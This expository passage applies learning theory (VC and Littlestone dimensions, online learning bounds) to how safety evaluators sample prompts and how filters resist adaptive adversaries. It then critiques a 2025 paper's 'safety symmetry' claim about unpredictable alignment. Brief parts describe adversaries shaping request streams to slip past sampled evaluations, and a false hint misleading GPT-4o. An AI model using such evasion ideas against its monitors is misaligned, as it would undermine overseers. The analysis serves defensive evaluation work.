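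Alon and colleagues also leave a gap between their upper and lower bounds. For independent prompts, every class needs a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension. For an adaptive adversary, they construct particular classes for which no sample smaller than order d/ε² represents the stream, even one chosen with full knowledge of the stream. But for an arbitrary class, they prove only that the evaluator must keep at least (1 − ε)d requests. With d = 100 and ε = 5%, that is 95 requests, while the upper bound is 40,000 times an unspecified constant, so some classes may need much smaller samples than the upper bound.

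For a whole neural network, the theorem is no more useful than the classical one, because the Littlestone dimension is at least as large as the VC dimension, which is already far too big to give a useful bound. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 billion) settings, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 16 billion. For a developer choosing among instructions of 20 tokens, the Littlestone dimension is at most 312, the same limit as for the VC dimension.

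An evaluator can often avoid the problem by keeping the adversary from learning which requests are in the sample. The stream then can't depend on the sample, and the VC dimension governs the margin again. Drawing the sample after the log closes has the same effect. A safety team that has to warn or suspend users could issue the warnings in delayed batches. This would at least reduce how often an attacker can react, but it would also leave harmful accounts active for longer.

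### Online learning instead of sampling

*Online learning*, the setting for which Littlestone defined his dimension, does not assume a fixed prompt distribution, so an adversary may choose every request. A filter labels each request as harmful or harmless, then receives the correct label and adjusts before the next request.

If some rule in the class is always right, Littlestone's method makes at most d mistakes over any number of requests. For thresholds on a million prompts of different severities, d is 19. If no rule is perfect, the best method makes on the order of √(dT) more mistakes over T requests than the best rule in the class. Alon and colleagues proved this by removing a logarithmic factor from the earlier bound. With d = 19 and a million requests, the excess is about 4,400 mistakes, up to a constant factor.

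These guarantees hold for arbitrary inputs, but they differ from what an evaluation provides. They limit how many mistakes the filter makes but not when it makes them, so one of the 19 could fall on the most important request. They apply to a filter that keeps changing, and someone has to label every request correctly, whereas an evaluator who samples 1% of traffic has to judge only that 1%. They also require a finite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on a continuous score have an infinite one, so an adversary can make any deterministic filter wrong every time, and a randomised one wrong half the time on average.

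The method may also have to use rules from outside the class. Suppose exactly one of N possible requests is harmful. A filter that labels every request harmless until the harmful one is revealed makes at most one mistake. But a developer who must always deploy a rule from the class has to guess the harmful request each time. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* shows that an adversary can then force on the order of log T mistakes. If the developer picks at random among the candidates not yet ruled out, the adversary can rule them out one at a time until only one is left. The expected number of mistakes is then 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/2, which is a little under ln N.

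The link between learning and sampling also applies only when verdicts have two values. According to *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023), with many possible labels, one property of the class determines whether online learning is possible, and another determines whether samples represent an adversary's stream.

### Does a hard-to-compute dimension make alignment unpredictable?

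Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, draw a much broader conclusion from the Littlestone dimension. They treat each reply as a set of tokens and consider the class of safe replies to forbidden requests. In their account, the model predicts whether candidate tokens belong to the safe reply, one at a time, so the Littlestone dimension of the class limits how low a guaranteed bound on its mistakes can be.

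Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2017 that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension of every class to within a constant factor. This holds even when the algorithm is given a complete table of which tokens belong to which replies. Spelda and Stritecky infer that nobody can predict how many mistakes a model will make on a forbidden request. They add that attackers therefore can't predictably break the model's alignment either, and call this "safety symmetry".

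The hardness theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The theorem rules out only a fast algorithm that works for *every* table, and the dimension is easy to find for many classes, such as thresholds. Spelda and Stritecky get a hard case by supposing that the safe replies come from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's construction, which encodes a difficult labelling problem, but they give no reason to think that safety training produces anything like it. The size of the class also always gives a rough upper limit on the dimension, which is at most 19 for a class of a million replies.

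Knowing the exact dimension would also be of little help, because it gives the worst-case number of mistakes for the best possible learner, and a language model isn't that learner. An evaluator can estimate how often a fixed model gives unsafe replies without knowing any dimension, because Hoeffding's bound doesn't contain one. Attackers don't need the dimension either, since they can search for a prompt that works by trying different ones.

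The paper's demonstrations are a handful of prompts about the hardness result itself, given to models from OpenAI and Google. The safe reply in these tests is "There is no efficient learner that can commit to a concrete mistake bound". Spelda and Stritecky split this reply with GPT-4o's tokenizer, count a path of 13 steps, and take 13 as the mistake bound. But 13 is a measure of the sentence's length. A complete tree of depth 13 needs 2¹³, or 8,192, different behaviours, and a class containing only this reply has a Littlestone dimension of zero.

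When Spelda and Stritecky attached the 2017 paper to the request, the models began with the expected sentence. When they added a false hint instead, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer. They explain both results by saying that the user already knew the safe reply, a case their theorem excludes. The results fit that explanation, but we would also expect them from any model that follows the material in its prompt. The false hint shows how little an attacker may need to know.
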